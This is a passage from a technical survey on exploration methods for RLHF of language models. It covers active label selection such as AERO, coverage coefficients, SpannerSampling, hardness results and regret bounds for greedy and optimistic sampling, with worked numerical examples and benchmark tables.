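where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels and Asghari and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ separately for each method. The formula assumes that both methods eventually approach a win rate of 100%. There were only 200,000 training prompts, so the curve for offline training has to hold over another factor of 5,000 to reach a billion labels.

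The forecast is sensitive to the fitted exponents. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the true ratio is 1.8, the gain at a million labels is about 230.

None of the regret bounds above covers this algorithm. The bounds for posterior sampling require exact draws from the posterior, which this algorithm approximates with 100 heads on a shared network. The algorithm also chooses the pair with the highest variance instead of acting on a single draw.

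Choosing better pairs is also limited to responses that the policy has already written. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response to each prompt once in a thousand attempts. If it writes 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, about 320 prompts will get an excellent one, compared with 40 if it writes only two per prompt. If the rate is one in a million, all 320,000 responses will probably include none. Better pairs speed up learning from responses that the policy is already likely to produce, while a bonus like XPO's is meant to help it find responses that it would otherwise almost never write.

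### Which prompts need a label?

Asghari and colleagues request a label for every prompt. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses fewer labels by skipping prompts on which the ensemble already agrees. Its method builds on SEA, an algorithm from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Both methods generate 20 responses to each prompt and score them with 20 small heads on a shared encoder. To choose a pair for labeling, they pick a head at random and take the response it scores highest, which is a form of Thompson sampling. The second response is the one whose difference in reward from the first varies most across the heads. Both methods also use the ensemble of heads to create synthetic labels for some pairs, and they train the policy with the DPO loss on real and synthetic labels together.

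AERO decides where to spend real labels in three steps:

1. Each head votes for its favorite of the 20 responses. The entropy of the votes measures disagreement. It is 0 if all the heads agree, 0.33 if they split 18 to 2, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses.
2. A standard statistical rule splits each batch of 128 prompts into a group with high entropy and one with low entropy. Prompts in the first group get a real label.
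3. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The reward model never trains on these synthetic labels, because it would then be learning from its own guesses.

AERO also skips pairs that are close to a toss-up, meaning the typical head predicts a preference probability between 0.29 and 0.71. During the first eight batches, every prompt gets a real label, because the untrained heads can't yet identify the easy prompts.

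Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with Online DPO, SEA and COPO. COPO (Bai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for responses that the learner has rarely seen. The learner almost never sees exactly the same response twice, so a network estimates how familiar each one is. The network learns to predict random coin flips of +1 or −1, with a new flip each time a response appears. After $n$ appearances, its best prediction is the average of $n$ flips, whose square is $1/n$ on average. Singhal and colleagues had to adapt COPO to their setting, so their results are weaker evidence about the original method.

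The table gives the final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of real labels in parentheses:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO, adapted | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
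| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and at most about half as many as Online DPO. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's only on the Qwen model. On the small Llama model, the difference was well within the margin of error, and the 8-billion-parameter results come from one run per method.

Singhal and colleagues found that choosing prompts for labeling by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than choosing the same share at random, at every label budget. But their experiments also suggest that the number of labels was not the main limit on performance. In single runs on the small Llama model, they fixed the share of prompts with real labels in advance and measured the win rate against the starting model. A share of 15% used 10,400 labels and reached 66.2%, while a share of 65% used 39,800 labels and reached 66.8%.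 AERO's automatic rule used about 27,000 labels and reached 64% to 65%, so it saves fewer labels than it could.

In a separate check, the synthetic labels matched the real labeler's on only 76% of 6,381 pairs, even though AERO had selected these pairs because the ensemble was confident about them.

AERO saves labels by using more computation. Three runs on the small Llama model took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for Online DPO, mostly because AERO generated ten times as many responses. The extra computation may be worthwhile when people provide the labels, but it is less attractive when another model does, as in these experiments.

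As with SEA, no regret bound covers AERO as implemented. Its voting rule comes from query by committee, a method from the 1990s with strong guarantees in a simpler theoretical setting, where the committee isn't also used to train a policy.

Results on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, didn't confirm the ranking. After a correction for length and formatting, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% with AERO, 17.7% with Online DPO, 15.8% with SEA and 17.0% before any of this training. The margins of error overlap.

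The labeler was also a reward model that always prefers the response with the higher score, so one label is enough to show which response it prefers, however close the scores are. With noisy human answers, the learner would need about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish a preference probability of 0.526 from 0.5 at two standard errors, so the label budgets in the table may not apply to human labelers.

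## Does a pretrained model make exploration cheaper to compute?

The learner in Kane and colleagues' hard problems has to find one assignment among $2^{100}$ with nothing to guide it. But a language model starts from a reference policy that already produces fluent text and often gives correct answers. Foster and colleagues find that, for a learner that can only sample responses from the model, how much this helps depends on how often the reference policy produces the responses that the best policy would.

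### Counting draws from the model

In this framework, the learner makes two kinds of queries. A reward query returns a noisy score for one response. A sampling query returns a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, along with its $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$. The learner can choose which policy in its class generates the response if it has the strong oracle, but the weak oracle always uses the reference policy. The learner knows the features only of responses it has sampled, so it can't work out which unseen response would be most informative. Each sampling query takes at least one unit of time, so a lower bound on the number of sampling queries is also a lower bound on running time.

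The policies are linear softmax policies, which reweight the reference policy by a linear score:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big).$$

The best regularized policy has this form if the true reward is linear in the features. Foster and colleagues offer the class as a simple model of fine-tuning only a network's last layer.

The coverage coefficient measures how good the starting point is:

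$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the reference policy before a good one turns up. For a response whose reward is higher than the usual one's by 1 but which is a million times rarer, the coefficient is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and about a million at $\beta=0.05$. It never exceeds $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest difference in reward. The coefficient is a maximum over prompts, so one prompt with a rare good answer is enough to make it large.

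Coverability, which appears in XPO's guarantee, is a weaker requirement because it allows any data distribution in place of the reference policy. This is why XPO and Online DPO need such different amounts of data. When the number of features is fixed, Online DPO can need on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ reward queries, since it finds good responses only when they happen to be sampled. XPO needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ queries to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, however bad the coverage is. With ten features and $\epsilon=0.1$, XPO needs on the order of 10,000 queries, compared with about a million for Online DPO in the example with $\beta=0.05$. But XPO's figure assumes that the learner can find the exact minimum of a nonconvex loss.

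### One hidden response

Foster and colleagues proved that good data efficiency can't make up for bad coverage when it comes to computation. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $Y$ be the number of possible responses, and let $C$ be the largest coverage coefficient the algorithm has to handle. Any algorithm that reliably comes within 1/4 of the best value either makes at least $Y/8$ reward queries or makes at least on the order of

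$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\big\}$$

sampling queries, even with the strong oracle. With $Y=10^{470}$, the first option is hopeless.

At $\beta=0.05$ and $d=8{,}000$, both exponents are 10 and both exponential terms are about 22,000. With bad coverage, the number of sampling queries needed can therefore reach that order, ignoring a constant factor. If $C$ is 100, the bound drops to the order of 100.

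The proof uses a single prompt. The reference policy almost always writes an ordinary response with reward 0, but once in 22,000 attempts it writes a hidden response with reward 1. The hidden response's feature vector is an unknown direction $\theta^*$, and every other response's feature vector is zero. The best regularized policy writes the hidden response almost every time, so its expected reward is close to 1. Subtracting the KL penalty of about 0.5 leaves a value of about 0.5. A learner that never finds the hidden response has a value close to 0.

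The learner can try to guess $\theta^*$ and draw from $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its guess. This multiplies the odds of the hidden response by $\exp(\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle/\beta)$. In 8,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and their inner product typically has a magnitude of about 0.011. A random guess therefore typically changes the odds by a factor of about 1.25. The learner can instead draw from the reference policy until the hidden response appears, which takes about 22,000 attempts.

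Guessing works much better in low dimensions. With ten features, about 1 in 17 random directions has an inner product of at least 0.5 with $\theta^*$, and the resulting policy produces the hidden response at least half the time. The term $e^{\beta^2d/2}$ accounts for this. A learner with the weak oracle can't guess this way because it can't draw from $\pi_\theta$, so in this example it needs about 22,000 draws in any dimension.

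XPO would solve the problem after one or two rounds if the learner could minimize the XPO loss exactly. XPO adds the log-probability of the ordinary response to the loss, and this term is lowest when $\theta=\theta^*$, so exact minimization would reveal the hidden direction before the learner had seen the hidden response. But the log-probability includes a sum over all responses, and a learner that can only sample doesn't know this sum until it has drawn the hidden response.

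In practice, coverage depends on the task. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which drawing many responses from an existing model produces a correct one, which suggests that coverage is often good. Those studies provide little evidence about problems that no current model ever solves.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and runs in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\beta$ and the coverage coefficient. It uses only the weak oracle and works in two phases.

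The first phase collects a small set of pairs of responses, the spanner, whose features point in as many relevant directions as possible. For each prompt, the learner draws many pairs from the reference policy. For each pair it computes

$$\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z},\qquad z=\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'),$$

where $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of $zz^\top$ over the pairs in the spanner. This is the usual measure of unfamiliarity for linear functions. As soon as it exceeds a threshold $\nu$, the learner asks for the two rewards, adds the pair to the spanner and goes on to the next prompt.

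The number of reward queries in this phase is bounded regardless of how many pairs the learner draws. Each queried pair increases the determinant of $\Sigma$ by a fixed factor, which can happen only a limited number of times, as in the bound on the eluder dimension of linear functions. The learner can therefore draw a thousand times as many responses without requesting many more labels. In the hidden-response example, pairs of ordinary responses have $z=0$ and never trigger a query. The hidden response appears after about 11,000 pairs, and the learner requests a label because its features are new.

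In each round of the second phase, the learner fits the reward by least squares, draws two responses to a new prompt, and queries both rewards. One response, $y'$, comes from the reference policy. The other, $y$, comes from a softmax policy for the fitted reward, modified so that the fitted difference in reward is zero if the pair is unfamiliar by the same test. At the end, the learner returns a randomly chosen policy from this phase.

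The change is meant to limit the computation needed for sampling, though it looks like the opposite of optimism because it gives unfamiliar responses no advantage. At $\beta=0.05$, an estimate that is too high by 1 for a rare response would multiply its odds by 485 million, and the learner could not draw from such a policy using the reference policy alone. The learner sets $\nu$ so that the error for a familiar pair is at most $\beta$, which changes the odds by a factor of at most $e$. For most prompts, the policy therefore stays about as close to the reference policy as the best policy does.

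The learner can then use rejection sampling, which means drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with a probability that grows with its fitted reward. Suppose $\beta=0.2$, one response in 100 has a fitted reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The learner keeps every response with a fitted reward of 1 and one in 148 of the others. On average, it keeps one draw in 60, and 60% of the responses it keeps have a fitted reward of 1.

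Leaving out logarithms, Foster and colleagues prove that SpannerSampling needs

$$T_{\text{data}}\approx\frac{R^2d^2}{\beta\min\{\epsilon,\beta\}},\qquad T_{\text{comp}}\approx C_{\text{cov}}\,\frac{R^2}{\beta^2}\,T_{\text{data}}^2$$

reward queries and sampling queries. The coverage coefficient doesn't appear in the first bound. When $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of reward queries grows like $1/\epsilon$ instead of the $1/\epsilon^2$ in XPO's bound.

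With ten features, $R=1$ and $\beta=\epsilon=0.05$, the bounds are 40,000 reward queries and 640 billion sampling queries for each unit of coverage. If the coverage coefficient is 22,000, the sampling bound is $1.4\times10^{16}$ responses, which is too many to generate in practice even though the running time is polynomial. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the exponents in these bounds can be lowered.

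Using the finished policy also takes a lot of computation. Its weights don't define a model that writes responses directly, so every response requires further rejection sampling. With the algorithm's constants and 10,000 rounds in the second phase, each response takes at least 25,000 draws when the coverage coefficient is 10 and about 55 million when it is 22,000. Most of these constants are surely larger than necessary. The algorithm also requires the coverage coefficient, or an upper bound on it, as an input.

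### Why a better training loss is not enough

Most exploration methods for language models change the training loss, then collect labels on the trained model's responses. Foster and colleagues call these methods proper because every response they submit for a reward is a fresh draw from some policy in the class. Online DPO and XPO are proper, but SpannerSampling isn't, because it discards most of its draws before requesting a label and uses altered policies in its second phase.

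If even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve satisfiability, then no proper method can both use only polynomially many labels and run in polynomial time on every problem with linear softmax policies. This holds even if the running time may grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, which would be enough to handle the worst possible coverage.

The proof starts from the logical problem of making as many clauses true as possible, where each clause requires several variables to have particular values. Each clause becomes a response, and the best assignment becomes the hidden parameter $\theta^*$. An additional null response gives no information about the reward. Every policy in the class almost always produces the null response, unless its parameter corresponds to an assignment that makes many clauses true. A proper learner has to find such a parameter to get informative labels, and finding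 one is already a hard problem.

A learner that may filter its draws avoids this difficulty. It draws from the reference policy, discards the null responses, and requests labels only for the rest, so it needs many draws but few labels. A proper learner could wait for the same responses, but it would use a label on every null response it drew before them.

The theorem shows that XPO's loss has no polynomial-time implementation in general, even for linear softmax policies, which answers a question Xie and colleagues had raised. The theorem doesn't apply to the Gemma experiment, in which the learner picked one of 120 pairs for labeling. It also doesn't rule out training methods that use a different class of policies, and Foster and colleagues ask whether another form of regularization would produce policies that explore more easily.

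### Exploring one token at a time

Coverage can be good for each token but very poor for the whole response. Suppose the best policy gives the right token twice the probability that the reference policy does at each of 100 steps. The ratio between the policies is then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for the whole response. A learner that samples complete responses has practically no chance of finding the right one, but a learner that can retry each token needs only a few attempts per step if it can identify which partial responses are promising.

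Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that does this under an additional assumption. It works backwards from the last token, fits a softmax policy for each position, and keeps a small set of partial texts with unfamiliar features. It queries rewards only for complete responses. It has to return to earlier partial texts and continue them differently, which is easy with a language model. The number of sampling queries is polynomial in the largest ratio for a single token instead of the ratio for a whole response, and it doesn't depend on vocabulary size. A step can also be a longer passage, such as one lemma in a proof.

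The additional assumption is that the best policy is a linear softmax policy at every token. Linear rewards don't guarantee this, because the best next token depends on how well the text can continue, which is measured by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's possible completions. The logarithm of this average is generally not linear in the features of the partial text. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept because its other polynomial factors are much worse than those of SpannerSampling.

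### Linear features and numerical rewards

The guarantees for both algorithms require linear features. Foster and colleagues expect their results to extend to policy classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but they don't know what would replace the spanner for transformers, the networks behind current language models. With a neural network, even testing whether a pair is unfamiliar would require the difficult search for the width of a confidence set.

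SpannerSampling also learns from scores, such as those from a program that checks proofs. Adapting it to comparisons only requires replacing least squares with the logistic loss. The number of labels then grows by a factor of order $e^R$, because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. For reward differences up to $R = 5$, $e^R$ is about 150.

The lower bound for the hidden response also applies to comparisons, again by simulation. Rewards in that problem have no noise, so a learner that observes them can generate Bradley-Terry comparisons itself.

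### Can KL regularization replace a bonus?

The reference policy also helps through the KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that fits the reward by maximum likelihood in each round and computes the best regularized policy for the fitted reward. It draws one response from that policy and one from the reference policy, and a person compares them. The learner uses no bonus, confidence set or posterior.

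A greedy learner without regularization can get stuck forever, as in Foster and Rakhlin's example with two options. Regularization prevents this by making the optimal policy for any reward function random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of each response under this policy is between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. The learner therefore always has some chance of trying any response that the reference policy can produce.

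Regularization also makes small errors cheap. For a fitted reward $\hat r$, Wu and colleagues use the inequality

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi_{\hat r})\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{r'}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where $r'$ is a reward function somewhere between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. The loss depends on the square of the error because the objective is smooth and flat at its maximum. Suppose two responses are equally good, the reference policy writes each half the time, and $\beta=0.1$. If the learner overestimates one of them by 0.02, it writes that response 55% of the time and loses about 0.0005. Halving the error reduces the loss to a quarter of that.

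After $t$ rounds, the error is typically of order $1/\sqrt t$ and its square of order $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$, so regret grows like $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$. More precisely, Wu and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions in the class, $\delta$ is the probability of failure and $d_E$ is a version of the eluder dimension. They prove a similar bound for general preferences, with cycles allowed, where the learner plays a regularized von Neumann winner for the fitted preferences. This was the first logarithmic bound for that setting.

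Their version of the eluder dimension resembles the sequential extrapolation coefficient, but compares two reward functions with each other instead of one with the truth:

$$d_E=\max\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\Big\{1,\;\max_{r_1,r_2}\frac{\Delta_t^2}{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\Delta_i^2}\Big\}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much $r_1$ and $r_2$ disagree about the difference in reward between the two responses in round $i$, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. For linear rewards, $d_E$ is of order $d\log T$, but for the ten billion ReLU bumps with $\lambda=1$ it again reaches about six million. Greedy sampling therefore avoids computing with the confidence set, but its guarantee is still weak for classes with a large eluder dimension.

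### Where the exponential enters

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ arises because the inequality measures the average error under $\pi_{r'}$, while the learner's data come from the policies it has run and from the reference policy. The proof converts one average into the other using the largest possible ratio between them. The factor is small when $\beta$ is about 1, but it is about 485 million at $\beta=0.05$.

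Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. A small version of the hidden-response problem shows that a greedy learner can't avoid some exponential factor in general. In this version, the reference policy writes the better response once in 22,000 attempts, $\beta=0.05$, and the class contains two reward functions. The first gives the rare response a reward of 1, and the second gives both responses a reward of 0. Both functions fit the data equally well until the rare response appears. If the greedy learner happens to choose the second, it follows the reference policy and waits about 11,000 rounds on average, losing about 0.5 in each. The delay isn't due to the size of the class, which is two, or its eluder dimension, which is 1. An optimistic learner would choose the first function and find the rare response almost immediately.

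The experiments don't test this case. They used six actions and $\beta=1$, so the best policy could make an action at most 2.7 times as likely as the reference policy did. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

A companion theorem about fixed data sets has explicit constants. For data from the reference policy, it guarantees a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$ after

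$$\frac6\beta\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

comparisons. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\log(N/\delta)=10$, this is about 12,000 for $\beta=1$ and 8 trillion for $\beta=0.1$.

### Replacing the exponential with a coverage assumption

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, from February 2026, removes the exponential factor by assuming that the learner already has a good way to explore. It models the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

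$$\Phi\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y')\big),$$

where $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$. Swapping the responses changes the sign of the score, as it should. Unlike Bradley-Terry, this model allows cycles. If three responses have features spaced evenly around a circle, a suitable $2\times2$ matrix makes each one beat the next 85% of the time.

The learner plays the regularized von Neumann winner for its current estimate of $\Theta$ against a fixed exploration policy. The features of the exploration policy's responses must vary in every direction. The constant $C_{\min}$ measures how much they vary by taking the smallest average squared component of the features over all directions. Since the feature vectors have length at most 1, $C_{\min}$ is at most $1/d$.

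For the logistic link, and leaving out constants and the slope of the link function, regret is of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}},\;\frac{d^2\sqrt T\log T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\Big\}.$$

The proof replaces the eluder dimension with the matrix argument that bounds it for linear functions. It doesn't use the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, so the fast rates also hold for other strongly convex penalties, meaning those that curve upward at least as much as some parabola. For comparison, the paper gives the factor in Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences as $e^{9/\beta}$, about $10^{39}$ at $\beta=0.1$.

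The polynomial factors are still large. With ten features, $C_{\min}=0.1$, $\beta=0.1$ and a million rounds, both terms exceed a million, which is the maximum possible regret at 1 per round. A second algorithm explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{rT/\beta}/C_{\min}^2$, where $2r$ is the largest possible rank of $\Theta$. With $r=1$ and the same numbers, that is about 316,000, which is below the maximum.

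The assumption about $C_{\min}$ can hide the original problem. Suppose the ordinary response in the hidden-response example has features $(1,0)$ and the hidden one has $(0,1)$. If the exploration policy writes each response half the time, $C_{\min}$ is ½, but such a policy has already found the hidden response. If the learner explores with the reference policy instead, $1/C_{\min}$ is about 22,000. The paper suggests that using an ensemble of models, or sampling at several temperatures (settings that make the output more or less random), can provide enough variety. This is plausible for common kinds of variation, but less plausible for a response that no available model writes.

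### Bringing optimism back

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, in October 2026, separated the effect of regularization from that of exploration. They study a learner that observes noisy rewards and samples from the softmax policy for some reward function $g$. If $g$ can be anything between the lower and upper confidence bounds, which includes greedy estimates, regret is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,e^{R/\beta}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t^2,$$

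where $w_t$ is the width at the chosen response and $R$ is the largest possible reward. If the learner uses the upper confidence bound itself as $g$, the exponential disappears. It also disappears on average over the prior if $g$ is a draw from the posterior.

A learner that underestimates a good response rarely generates it, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake. An upper confidence bound rules out underestimates, so the learner's own policy puts enough weight on the responses where its errors matter. A posterior draw can also underestimate, but its overestimates and underestimates balance on average, by the same symmetry as in ordinary Thompson sampling.

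Both methods also satisfy the older kind of bound, in which the widths aren't squared and $\beta$ doesn't appear. Up to logarithms, their regret is at most

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{DT},\;D/\beta\big\},$$

where $D$ is the size of the confidence set times an eluder-type sum like the one above, without the limit of 1. With $D=500$ and $\beta=0.05$, the second term becomes the smaller one after 200,000 rounds and stays at 10,000 from then on. For a greedy rule, the corresponding bound is 485 million times as large.

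Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh also connect this sum to Russo and Van Roy's eluder dimension. If the dimension grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$ as the precision $\epsilon$ shrinks, the sum grows only logarithmically with $T$. If the dimension grows like $\epsilon^{-a}$, their bound on the sum grows like $T^{a/(a+2)}$. For a ReLU with 20 inputs, $a$ is at least 10, so the bound on regret would grow at least like $T^{5/6}$. Logarithmic regret depends on a small eluder dimension as well as the penalty.

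The data-efficiency guarantees assume exact sampling and don't count computation. For a neural network, computing the upper confidence bound at even one response requires the difficult search for the width. If the learner can draw only from the reference policy, sampling from the optimistic policy may again take an enormous number of attempts.

### Has the exploration problem been solved?

The two-response example, with $\beta=0.05$ and a better response that appears once in 22,000 draws, shows where each method pays:

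| Method | Labels before it finds the response | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | About 11,000, if it starts with the wrong function | A fit to the data |
| XPO | One or two | The exact minimum of a nonconvex loss |
| SpannerSampling | One or two | About 11,000 pairs of draws |
| Sampling from the upper confidence bound | One or two | The confidence bound, and about 22,000 draws if only the reference policy is available |
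| Greedy sampling with an exploration policy | A few | A policy that already writes the response often |

For small $\beta$, the difficulty of exploration has mostly moved into the constants. In the greedy bounds, it is in a constant that doesn't depend on $T$, so a logarithmic rate can coexist with billions of useless rounds. With an exploration policy, it is in $C_{\min}$. When $\beta$ is about as large as the range of rewards, all these constants are small and greedy sampling is enough, but there is little to discover.

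SpannerSampling makes the most useful trade because it replaces human labels with samples from a model. A computer can generate 22,000 responses overnight, while 22,000 human comparisons would exceed the entire label budget of the Gemma experiment. The trade becomes impractical when good responses are much rarer. If only one in a trillion of the reference policy's responses is good, the learner needs about a trillion samples to find one, and the lower bound shows that for some problems no other way of using the same model would avoid this.
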